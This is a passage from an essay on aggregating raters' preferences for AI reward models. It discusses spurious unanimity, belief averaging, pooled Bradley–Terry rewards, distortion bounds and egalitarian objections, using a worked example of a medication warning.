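Mongin's results leave open whether to give up the Pareto condition or collective expected utility. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues against the Pareto condition. He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. Ann and Ben, for example, agree on the warning only because their differences in belief and in values cancel out.

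Mongin's main example is a bridge that an international organization would build, at no cost to the inhabitants, between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some inhabitants expect the bridge to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

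He argues that a planner needs reasons for a decision, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. If the planner may draw only on the inhabitants' preferences and their reasons for them, the planner must therefore rely on the reasons. Here those reasons conflict, and the Pareto condition doesn't indicate which ones to accept. The planner may still decide to build the bridge, but only after judging what it will do and whether that would be good.

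Such cases are common if people can bet on enough different events. Suppose Ann prefers outcome x to y and thinks some event is more likely than not, while Ben prefers y to x and thinks the event is less likely than not. Both will then prefer an action that gives x if the event happens and y otherwise over one that does the reverse. Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, any difference between two people's probabilities, however small, produces events of this kind.

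Mongin thinks agreement can also be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first result and the other wants only the second. Both groups support the bridge because each accepts the result it dislikes to get the one it wants.

That version is much less convincing, because it would also rule out ordinary compromises. Ann and Ben both prefer the hedged answer to a coin flip between the full answer and a refusal, but for different reasons. Ann likes the information the hedged answer gives, and Ben likes what it leaves out. Neither has to be wrong about anything. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) make a better distinction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but when a trade depends on incompatible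 beliefs, at least one person may be mistaken.

They therefore require, in addition to unanimity, that some shared belief would lead every person to the same preference. The warning fails this test because Ann approves only if q is above 55%, and Ben only if it is below 45%. If the loss were −0.8 instead of −1.2, Ann would approve whenever q was above 44%, and Ben whenever it was below 56%. The warning would then pass, because both would approve at a shared belief of 50%, even if their actual beliefs were still 90% and 10%. Their utilities would also add up to +0.2 in both states.

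### Counting unanimity only where beliefs agree

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) keeps collective expected utility and weakens the Pareto condition. In its main example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel gives each an expected utility of 0.1, although their actual utilities add up to −4 whoever wins.

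Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) restrict the Pareto condition to actions whose results depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. If everyone is indifferent between two such actions, the collective must be too. They prove that this condition holds if and only if the collective's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. Excluding negative weights and dictators requires further conditions.

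A simple case shows why the condition leads to averaging beliefs. Suppose everyone thinks an event has an even chance of happening. Then everyone is indifferent between an action that gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and one that swaps x and y. The collective must also be indifferent, so if it prefers x to y, it too must give the event an even chance. The full proof extends this argument to other probabilities.

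The collective should not always accept a probability just because everyone shares it. In an example from Mongin's paper, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing each other's ball. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people happen to draw white ones. Each thinks the other's ball is probably black, so each gives only a 5% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who hears both answers and knows how the draws worked can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The restricted Pareto condition would still make the collective use 5%.

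Economists call this complementary ignorance. Each person has evidence that the others lack, and averaging their conclusions discards it. The same could happen if Ann and Ben had read different studies of how users react to warnings.

Averaging probabilities also conflicts with learning from evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a variant of the duel. The first gentleman wins only in state 1, and in state 3 the second wins because he has a better weapon. Both then learn that his weapon is no better, which rules out state 3.

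| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | After the news: state 1 | After the news: state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 85% | 5% | 10% | 94% | 6% |
| Second gentleman | 15% | 15% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary average | 50% | 10% | 40% | 72% | 28% |
| Geometric average | 51% | 12% | 37% | 80% | 20% |

If the group had started from its own average of 50%, 10% and 40% and updated on the news, it would give state 1 a probability of 50/60, or 83%. Averaging the two gentlemen's updated beliefs gives 72%. The duel has a positive expected utility for the group at 83% and a negative one at 72%, so the choice of method determines whether the group should favor it. A group that updates one way before a decision and another way after it can't stick to its plans.

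Dietrich's solution is to add utilities as usual but to combine beliefs by a geometric average:

p_group(s) ∝ p₁(s)^(w₁) × … × pₙ(s)^(wₙ), where w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

News that everyone receives multiplies each person's probability for a state by the same factor. Because the exponents add up to 1, the group's probability is multiplied by that factor too. The group therefore ends up with the same probabilities whether it combines people's beliefs before or after the news. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, only rules of this form keep the group's preferences consistent as it learns. The proof assumes continuity and a Pareto condition that applies only when people agree about the probability of every event.

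But geometric averages give extreme opinions a lot of influence. If Ann is 99% sure of something and Ben is 50% sure, an equal-weight geometric average gives 91%, while an ordinary average gives 74.5%. If any rater with a positive weight gives a state a probability of zero, the group's probability for that state is also zero. A developer who uses this method would have to prevent one overconfident rater from ruling out a real danger.

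It seems odd for a theorem about fair aggregation to determine what the developer should believe about users. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, make this objection to both methods. Choosing how to weigh people's interests is an ethical problem and choosing a probability is a problem of evidence, so they solve the two separately. They do this by applying the Pareto condition only to events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even when their other beliefs are very different.

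Ann and Ben may disagree about whether tomorrow will be warm, but both will give about a one-in-ten chance that the sixth decimal place of the temperature is a 7. Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of events for which the differences between people's probabilities shrink towards zero. If the collective respects unanimous preferences about gambles on these events, its utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, but its beliefs can be anything.

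This suits a developer well, because a model's random choice between two responses is also a gamble whose chances everyone can accept. Unanimous preferences about such gambles can support the sum of utilities, and evidence can settle how likely it is that most users manage alone. However, the developer has to find and defend that probability without help from the theorem. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for combining beliefs, but developers can use their result about utilities without it.

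### Giving up collective expected utility

A developer who wants to respect every unanimous preference could rank actions by the sum of each rater's own expected utility. Adding the warning then scores 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.56, so the developer adds it. Mongin shows that the sum satisfies all the Pareto conditions, whatever people believe, as long as the collective's utility function can change from state to state. Here the collective has mostly Ann's values in one state and mostly Ben's in the other.

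But the developer then adds a warning that lowers the raters' total utility however users react. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that the collective should prefer an action that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some. If the developer judges each result by adding the raters' utilities, it is hard to see why uncertainty about the result would justify the warning.

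Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, think unanimity should sometimes win. In one of their examples, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better in a test. Each child thinks they have only a one-in-three chance of doing better, so each expects about 2.7 years (8/3) from the second plan. Both prefer the first plan, although the second gives eight years in total instead of six, whoever does better.

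The example is weaker than it looks. One of the children will do better, so their chances should add up to 1, but two chances of one in three add up to only two thirds, which is too pessimistic. No shared belief would make both children prefer the first plan. If that plan still seems better, that may be because it treats the children equally, which has nothing to do with respecting their beliefs.

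Ceron and Vergopoulos require the collective to prefer an action only if it is better both for every person and in every state. Their rule mixes the two ways of scoring actions:

γ × (sum of people's own expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (collective expected utility)

With these numbers, the warning scores 1.56γ − 0.2(1 − γ), so the developer adds it if γ is above about 11%. The rule doesn't determine γ, which measures how far the developer is willing to defer to people's beliefs. Unless γ is 0 or 1 or everyone has the same beliefs, the rule doesn't fully satisfy either principle.

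A different theory of rational choice under uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a broad class of preferences that respect statewise dominance, including those of cautious people who consider several probabilities and focus on the worst. If everyone, including the collective, has preferences in this class and people's tastes differ enough, the collective can satisfy Strong Pareto only if all the people maximize expected utility and have the same beliefs.

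### Weights that shift towards the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies what follows if a machine does respect people's conflicting beliefs. It considers two parties, such as companies or countries, that might share one AI system instead of building rival ones. Each will find sharing more attractive if it believes the system will serve it well. Critch therefore looks for policies that are Pareto optimal when each party judges by its own beliefs, which means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

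Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. A robot will see the cake and divide it. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

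No robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights will do this. It will give Alice the whole cake only if her share of the weight is at least two thirds, and Bob the whole cake only if her share is at most one third. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to change the weights as it makes observations:

new weight ∝ old weight × (probability the person gave to what the robot has seen)

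If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90% of the weight and gets the whole cake. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, but it changes the weight the robot gives each person instead of what the robot believes. The robot also evaluates each action for Alice using Alice's beliefs, and for Bob using Bob's. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's sum as a special case.

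Small differences in belief can shift the weights a lot. Suppose one person gives each of ten independent observations a 60% chance and the other gives each a 40% chance. If all ten occur, the first person's weight grows by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, relative to the second's. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that shifts its weights this way and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

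Critch and Russell describe the process as settling a bet, and the cake example has the same structure as the warning. Splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30, so the bet leads to a lower total whatever the colour. Someone who gives no weight to spurious unanimity would tell the robot to split the cake.

The case for shifting weights is therefore strongest when the parties own a system together, understand the bet and would otherwise refuse to cooperate. Critch and Russell assume that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they point out that the loser must be willing to honour the deal afterwards. Raters have made no such deal. If users react as Ben predicted, a developer who started with equal weights and followed this rule would from then on count Ben's values nine times as much as Ann's, even on prompts unrelated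 to medicine. A rater's record of predictions is a good reason to trust their future predictions more, but not to give their interests more weight.

### Finding factual disagreements in preference data

Most preference data don't show whether raters agree about the facts. In the warning example, the developer would see two approvals and no disagreement. When disagreement is visible, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates it into noise, which comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. The second category is too broad for a developer who wants utilities, because it includes factual beliefs as well as values. Ann's 90%, for example, is a factual belief that evidence could show to be wrong.

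Raters often make factual mistakes even when the correct facts are in the text they are comparing. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a dataset in which researchers planted one to three false names, numbers or dates in one of two long responses, and tried not to change its style. Three annotators then compared the pairs. On average, 18% of their answers were ties, and 76.83% of the rest favoured the more accurate response, so they chose the less accurate one in roughly 19% of all comparisons. They may sometimes have noticed the errors and preferred that response anyway, but they probably missed many of them, since planting the errors changed little else.

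A developer could find such cases by having someone check a factual claim and then asking the rater again. Suppose Ann prefers a full answer that gives a minimum gap of four hours between tablets. The developer shows her the manufacturer's leaflet, which gives six, and she switches to the hedged answer. Her first choice reflected a mistake about the leaflet's contents as well as her values. If she sticks with the full answer, she may value its openness enough to overlook the error, or she may not trust the leaflet.

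Raters also change their minds for no particular reason, so the developer needs a comparison group. If 20% of choices reverse after a check that contradicts the preferred response, and 8% reverse when the developer simply repeats the question, only the extra 12 percentage points are evidence of factual error. The developer should also show raters checks that confirm the preferred response. If these cause as many reversals as the contradicting checks, raters may be reacting to the interruption instead of the evidence.

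*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should build diagnostic questions into preference datasets, because they need to know what raters' answers measure before they aggregate them. Its main concern is answers that reflect no genuine preference at all. Raters like Ann and Ben, who have clear values but conflicting beliefs, need different questions. For the warning, the developer could ask:

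| Question | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model show the warning? | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is it that most users will manage alone? | 90% | 10% |
| If you knew that most would manage alone, should it show the warning? | Yes | No |
| If you knew that most would ask a pharmacist, should it show the warning? | No | Yes |

The answers to the last two questions reveal the conflict, no matter who is right about users. The developer can then use standard gambles with stated chances to measure how much each rater would gain or lose in each case. With the numbers above, the gains and losses add up to a negative total in both cases, so the developer can reject the warning without running a trial.

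Existing annotation schemes split up questions in a similar way. In *REPA* (2025), a dataset of Russian responses, three annotators compared each pair on separate types of error, such as failing to follow the request, and also said which response they preferred overall. The developer could add a question about accuracy to such a scheme. But *REPA* settles each label by majority vote, which would hide which rater held which belief. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also observes that annotators may weigh accuracy differently against conciseness, empathy or tone, and that these differences reflect their values. So the developer can correct Ann's belief that the gap is four hours, but shouldn't correct how much she cares about such errors.

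### Measuring beliefs and choosing a probability

People may state probabilities carelessly, so the developer could use bets to measure raters' probabilities. Ann chooses between a small prize if most users manage alone and the same prize with a stated chance p from a random draw. If she is indifferent when p is 90%, her probability that most users manage alone is 90%. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because both options give either the prize or nothing. But the prize must be worth the same to her however users react. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* explains that if the value of outcomes can depend on the state, a person's choices alone don't determine their probabilities.

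With a larger panel, these measurements give a direct test for spurious unanimity. For any action, the average of the raters' own expected utilities equals

(expected utility with average beliefs and average values) + (covariance of beliefs and values, added up over the states)

The covariance measures how strongly raters tend to expect the results they like. For Ann and Ben, the first part is −0.1 and the covariance is 0.88, which add up to 0.78. The warning appears beneficial only because each rater expects their own favourite result. If Dan and Eve join the panel, the covariance is zero and the average is −0.1. A developer should be suspicious of any action whose score is positive only because of the covariance.

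The next step is to reduce the disagreement itself. The developer can show all the raters the same evidence, including anything only one rater knows, so that nobody is in the position of the people with the urn. The developer can also state the chances in the question, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tablet orders. Everyone then judges the same lottery, if they accept the numbers. But Ann may read "70% of users asked a pharmacist" and privately assume that the study was bad. Another bet on how users react would show whether her belief has moved.

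If raters still disagree after seeing the evidence, the developer has to choose a probability for the collective. This takes power away from the raters, and Ceron and Vergopoulos object that ignoring people's beliefs is paternalistic. The developer can at least report how much depends on the choice. With 60% of the weight on Ann, for example, the warning is worth adding only if the chance that most users manage alone is above 73%. If the evidence puts that chance between 20% and 40%, the exact figure doesn't matter, because the whole range is below 73%. If the range is 60% to 80%, the developer needs a better trial to tell which side of 73% the chance is on.

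Utilities for single responses can also hide conflicting beliefs. Suppose the developer treats the answers with and without the warning as two texts, to which each rater assigns utilities of 0.78 and 0. The model chooses between them at random with known probabilities, so every premise of Harsanyi's theorem can hold. The raters' utilities for the answer with the warning then sum to 1.56. The sum falls to −0.2 only when the developer includes users' reactions in the description of the outcomes.

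More detail may reveal further disagreements about the facts. Ben gives −1.2 to users managing alone, perhaps because he thinks many of them will take too much. If Ann thinks hardly any will, some of their apparent difference in values is another difference in belief, and the developer can ask about overdoses in the same way. Mongin reports the objection that no consequence is ever final, since its value always depends on what happens next. In practice, the developer can stop when the raters' remaining differences no longer depend on anything a study or reference book could settle.

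## Checking that the collective reward respects unanimity and expected utility

Even if the developer has good utilities for every rater and everyone accepts the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies only if the collective ranks lotteries by expected utility and respects unanimous preferences. A developer can ask whether a trained reward meets these conditions and whether it should.

Any reward meets the expected-utility requirement, because the developer scores a lottery by its average reward. The KL penalty is not an average of this kind, so the full training objective is not an expected utility, but the penalty isn't meant to represent anyone's preferences. Unanimity is harder to guarantee, because most developers fit one reward to everybody's pooled comparisons instead of adding up each person's utility.

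### What a pooled reward adds up

Aouad and colleagues give a simple example in which a pooled reward differs from average utility. A new response is better than the old one by 1 for 70% of raters and worse by M for the other 30%. Everyone chooses with logistic errors. Raters in the majority pick the new response with probability σ(1) = 0.731, so their votes alone give it 0.7 × 0.731 = 51.2% of all choices. It wins more than half of its comparisons, and so gets the higher pooled reward, however large M is. But its average utility relative to the old response is 0.7 − 0.3M.

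| M | Average utility of the new response | Share of choices it wins | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

A rater who hates the new response can do no more than reject it every time. Once the harm M is large enough that the rater always does so, increasing M further doesn't change the data.

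A better analysis of the same win rates would not help, because two populations can produce the same win rate even when their average utilities have opposite signs. If every rater thought the new response better by 0.047, it would also win 51.2% of the time, but its average utility would be positive instead of −2.3. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the probability of choosing a response is not a linear function of the utility gap, as with the logistic function.

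The pooled reward doesn't violate unanimity here, because the raters disagree. Some positive weights reproduce the pooled reward. But when M is 10, those weights must count each person in the minority less than a quarter as much as each person in the majority, although nobody decided that they should.

A similar pattern appears when raters judge many responses. Aouad and colleagues assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. The pooled reward is then proportional to a sum of the raters' utilities with positive weights, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. But each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, which is highest for people who choose almost at random. A rater whose typical utility gap is 10 gets about a fifth of the weight of one whose typical gap is 1,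 and so has about twice the influence on the total instead of ten times. Aouad and colleagues write that the influence of the most decided raters vanishes in the limit, but their formula implies that it levels off.

### The sign estimator

The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the usual loss with a count of the comparisons that the reward ranks wrongly. With enough data, the learned reward matches the majority preference on each pair, as far as its functional form allows.

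If raters' utilities depart from the average symmetrically, so that any pattern of departures is as common as its mirror image, the response that most choices favour is the one with the higher average utility. When two responses have the same average utility, each rater who prefers one by some amount is matched by another who prefers the other by the same amount, so choices split evenly. If the average utility of one response then rises, its share of the choices rises above half.

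The 70/30 population is not symmetric. The new response still wins 51.2% of its comparisons, so the sign estimator would also rank it higher. The method cannot protect a small group that would lose a lot unless another group would gain as much.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people. They had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 survey respondents and state how likely each was to prefer one response to another, then fitted a utility function to each respondent's answers. Standard training produced a reward that pointed 63° away from the average utility in feature space. The sign estimator reduced the angle to 41° and lowered the share of pairs that the reward ranked differently from the average utility from 12% to 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it, but an error of 41° is still large.

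Even a perfect estimate would concern only sure outcomes, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so the argument from Harsanyi would still have a gap. At best, the sign estimator would recover the average of fitted rewards like Ann's and Ben's, and the hedged answer ranks last on that average.

### Ranking responses against everyone's wishes

A less demanding test is whether the pooled reward ever ranks a response below one that every rater likes less. The answer depends on how flexible the reward is.

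If the developer can give every response a separate reward, the fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores a response by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to one response's reward can improve the likelihood, so each response's predicted win rate must equal its actual one. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so the response that wins more often has the higher reward. If every rater ranks A above B, then A does at least as well as B against every other rival and always beats B, so A has the higher Borda count and the fit respects the unanimous preference.

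In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object that the rule can override a majority. In their example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest reward even though three of the five people put blue first.

A developer who relies on Harsanyi has no reason to object to this, since a sum of utilities can also override a majority whose preferences are weak. Green's influence is more worrying, because without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. The collective ranking of red and blue therefore depends on which other responses the developer sampled, whereas a sum of utilities with fixed weights would rank them the same way regardless. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make the problem worse because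 they produce many near-copies of the same answer. In this example, each extra copy of green would widen red's lead.

Real reward models can't store a separate number for each response, because they have to score responses that no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. They proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or many other convex losses, can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found an example of this failure with only four responses.

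The same thing can happen with Ann's and Ben's utilities. Suppose four raters share Ann's preferences, one shares Ben's, and none makes mistakes. The model can give a fourth response, a curt refusal that everyone likes slightly less than the ordinary refusal. The developer uses Ann's and Ben's utilities as the two features, so every possible reward is a weighted sum of them.

| | Full answer | Hedged answer | Refusal | Curt refusal |
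|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Best-fitting pooled reward | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.82 |

The best fit is 0.90 × u_Ann − 0.85 × u_Ben, which has the form of Harsanyi's sum but with a negative weight on Ben. It scores the curt refusal above the ordinary one, although all five raters prefer the ordinary one. Four of the five raters prefer the full answer to the hedged answer, but Ann's utility is almost the same for both, so the fit separates them mainly by scoring responses higher when Ben dislikes them. The two refusals differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

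Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can also occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They construct a special dataset for each case, so their result does not show that large reward models fail often. They also prove that linear rewards respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two options in every pair differ by the same amount. No ordinary dataset meets these conditions, but a developer could get closer to them by choosing or reweighting pairs. Ge and colleagues instead designed a voting rule for linear rewards that always respects unanimity, but using it would mean giving up the usual loss.

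### Unanimity about lotteries

These results concern individual responses, whereas Harsanyi's condition also covers lotteries over responses, so a pooled reward can pass every test on individual responses and still fail on lotteries.

Suppose the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from Ann and Ben, with the choice frequencies given earlier, and fits a separate reward to each response. The full answer beats the hedged answer in 62% of the pooled comparisons, the average of Ann's 97% and Ben's 27%. The hedged answer beats the refusal in 42%, and the full answer and the refusal each win half of the comparisons between them. In the best fit, the full answer's reward is 0.43 higher than the hedged answer's, and the refusal's is 0.38 higher than the hedged answer's.

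Ann and Ben disagree about every pair of responses, so no ranking of two responses can go against both of them. But they both prefer the hedged answer to a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal, even though the coin flip's average collective reward is 0.41 higher.

### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the results of comparison-based training can be. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking a over b is σ(β × (u(a) − u(b))). A larger β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. If the distortion is 2, the method may achieve only half of the best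 possible average utility.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward training | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

If the developer's sampling makes the two responses in a pair correlated, the distortion of standard training has no upper bound that depends only on β.

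Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, write the best possible value in full as

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

This ratio is 1.08 when β is 1. When β is 5, roughly the range of Ann's and Ben's fitted rewards, it is 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the achievable average utility. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because people who never make mistakes reveal only the order of their preferences. These ratios are worst cases, and they are meaningful only because the utilities run from 0 to 1, which already partly determines how one person's utility compares with another's.

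Nash learning, the method that achieves the best bound, looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. It does not use a reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend it partly because majority preferences can form a cycle. If Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red, then majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. No reward can represent this cycle, whereas Nash learning handles it by picking each colour a third of the time.

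A collective that ranks lotteries by majority in this way violates expected utility, since its preferences are not transitive. Yet it has a better guarantee of average utility than standard training. Standard training maximizes the average of a reward, which is the right form, but this does not help much if the reward's values are wrong.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups. Their method gives users different lotteries depending on their groups, and achieves the best possible bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If a developer can tell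 users apart, giving them different lotteries may raise average utility more than finding a better way to pool everyone.

### Diamond's fair coin

A developer might also reject one of the premises on purpose. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the collective maximizes expected utility. Suppose an AI agent has one pharmacist's appointment to give away, and two people need it equally, so giving it to either person is equally good. A collective that maximizes expected utility must then be indifferent between choosing one of them directly and tossing a fair coin, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of two equal utilities. But many people think the coin toss is better, since it gives both people a chance.

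Preferring the coin to giving one person the appointment outright doesn't go against a unanimous preference, because the coin is worse for that person and better for the other. This preference does violate the independence axiom, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Diamond, along with Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, for the objection that moral rankings need not satisfy that axiom.

One reply is that the example leaves too much out of its descriptions of the outcomes. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because someone played favourites. If the description of each outcome includes how the agent chose, the coin flip is no longer an average of the two original outcomes, and the collective can prefer it without violating expected utility. The developer then has to say who the unfairness is bad for. If the two people mind it, their utilities should include it, and so will the sum. If neither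 minds, a collective that gives something up for fairness has a preference that nobody in the group holds, and it violates Pareto indifference.

Another reply is that a collective that prefers a toss to a sure award would keep tossing and never make the appointment. If the first person wins the toss, the collective again faces a choice between a sure award and a toss, so it should toss again. Diamond's defenders can sensibly answer that the first toss already gave both people their chance, but this answer makes the history part of the outcome, as the first reply proposed.

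I find no reason in either reply to dismiss the intuition, only to locate it.

A reward on single responses gives no credit for a fair chance. If the full answer and the refusal have equal rewards, training leaves the odds between them as they were in the starting model, perhaps 95 to 5. To reward a fair chance, the developer would have to calculate each person's expected utility and then combine these in a way that favours balance, for example by multiplying them. In the appointment example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if a coin decides and zero if either person is certain to get the appointment. This objective needs a separate utility function for each person, and the developer has to apply the objective to the model's whole distribution of responses.

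### Judging before or after the outcome is known

Egalitarians object to the unanimity premise instead. Suppose a shortened leaflet is worth 0.45 to both Ann and Ben. Both prefer a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal, because the flip is worth 0.5 to each of them in advance. But however the coin lands, one of them gets their best response and the other gets their worst. A developer who cares about equality and knew how the coin would land might choose the leaflet either way. It seems odd for that developer to choose the flip just because the result is still unknown.

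Ann and Ben agree about the probabilities here, so their unanimity is not spurious. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several authors who accept the Pareto condition for sure outcomes but reject it under uncertainty.

The order of the calculation separates this view from Diamond's. Suppose the developer looks only at whichever rater does worse:

| | Sum of expected utilities | Lower of the two expected utilities | Average of the lower final utility |
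|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortened leaflet | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hedged answer | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The middle column averages over the coin's outcomes before comparing the raters. It ranks the coin flip above the full answer, as Diamond would, and never reverses a strict preference that both raters share. The last column compares the raters first and then averages over the outcomes. It satisfies expected utility, and the developer can use it as an ordinary reward on responses, but it ranks the leaflet above a coin flip that both raters prefer.

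Defenders of the Pareto condition can object that choosing the leaflet benefits no one, since it gives both raters worse prospects. If Ann and Ben dislike unequal results, their own utilities should already reflect that. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that the sum can favour equality without any extra term. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. Summing utilities that reflect people's caution about their own risks thus gives more weight to gains for the worse off. But the sum still treats correlated and anti-correlated results as equally good, as in the fruit example.

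This difference matters when a model serves many users. If the model randomizes separately for each user, about half get the full answer and half get a refusal. If the developer tosses one coin for everyone, all users get the same treatment. Each user has the same chance of a full answer under both policies, so a summed reward scores the policies equally. An egalitarian objective would have to score all users' outcomes jointly to distinguish the two policies.

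Wojtowicz and colleagues add limits to their weighted sum on how much any person or group may lose. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. Such limits may be wise, but Harsanyi's theorem does not support them. A limit that takes effect acts like an increase in the protected person's weight, and the size of that increase depends on the model's other options, so no fixed weights describe the result. More egalitarian objectives also need more data. Halpern and colleagues note that with one comparison per rater, it is impossible to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

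The unanimity premise is a reasonable default for most chatbot answers, because they don't allocate anything scarce. A developer whose agent allocates appointments or refunds has more reason to drop it, but should then no longer cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify summing individual rewards.

### A test with unanimous pairs

A developer who keeps the premise can test a trained reward against it:

1. Recruit a small panel of raters who often disagree, and set aside prompts that played no part in training.
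2. Show every rater the same pairs of responses twice, some days apart, with the order swapped. Keep the pairs on which all the answers match.
3. Count how often the reward ranks the rejected response higher, and record the size of each reversal.
4. Repeat the procedure with pairs that include lotteries, scoring each lottery by its average reward.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) makes a similar comparison between a reward model's choices and people's, treating the model as one more annotator.

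The repetition matters because single answers are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same option again for 73.9% of the pairs they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". Three raters with no preference will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but if each answers twice, all six answers will match only about 3% of the time.

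The panel's agreement also may not extend to other people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of raters on a public dataset and found that they disagreed with each other on 9.2% of the 2,885 items on which each pool was unanimous. Many datasets can't be used for this test. PRISM, for example, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. Very large panels don't work well either, because unanimity becomes rare. If each of 20 raters independently has a 90% chance of picking the better response, all 20 will pick it only about 12% of the time.

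For the lotteries, the developer should look for prompts on which raters rank the responses differently, then offer choices between a middling response and a gamble between the two extremes, using several stated probabilities. The choice between the hedged answer and the coin flip is one example.

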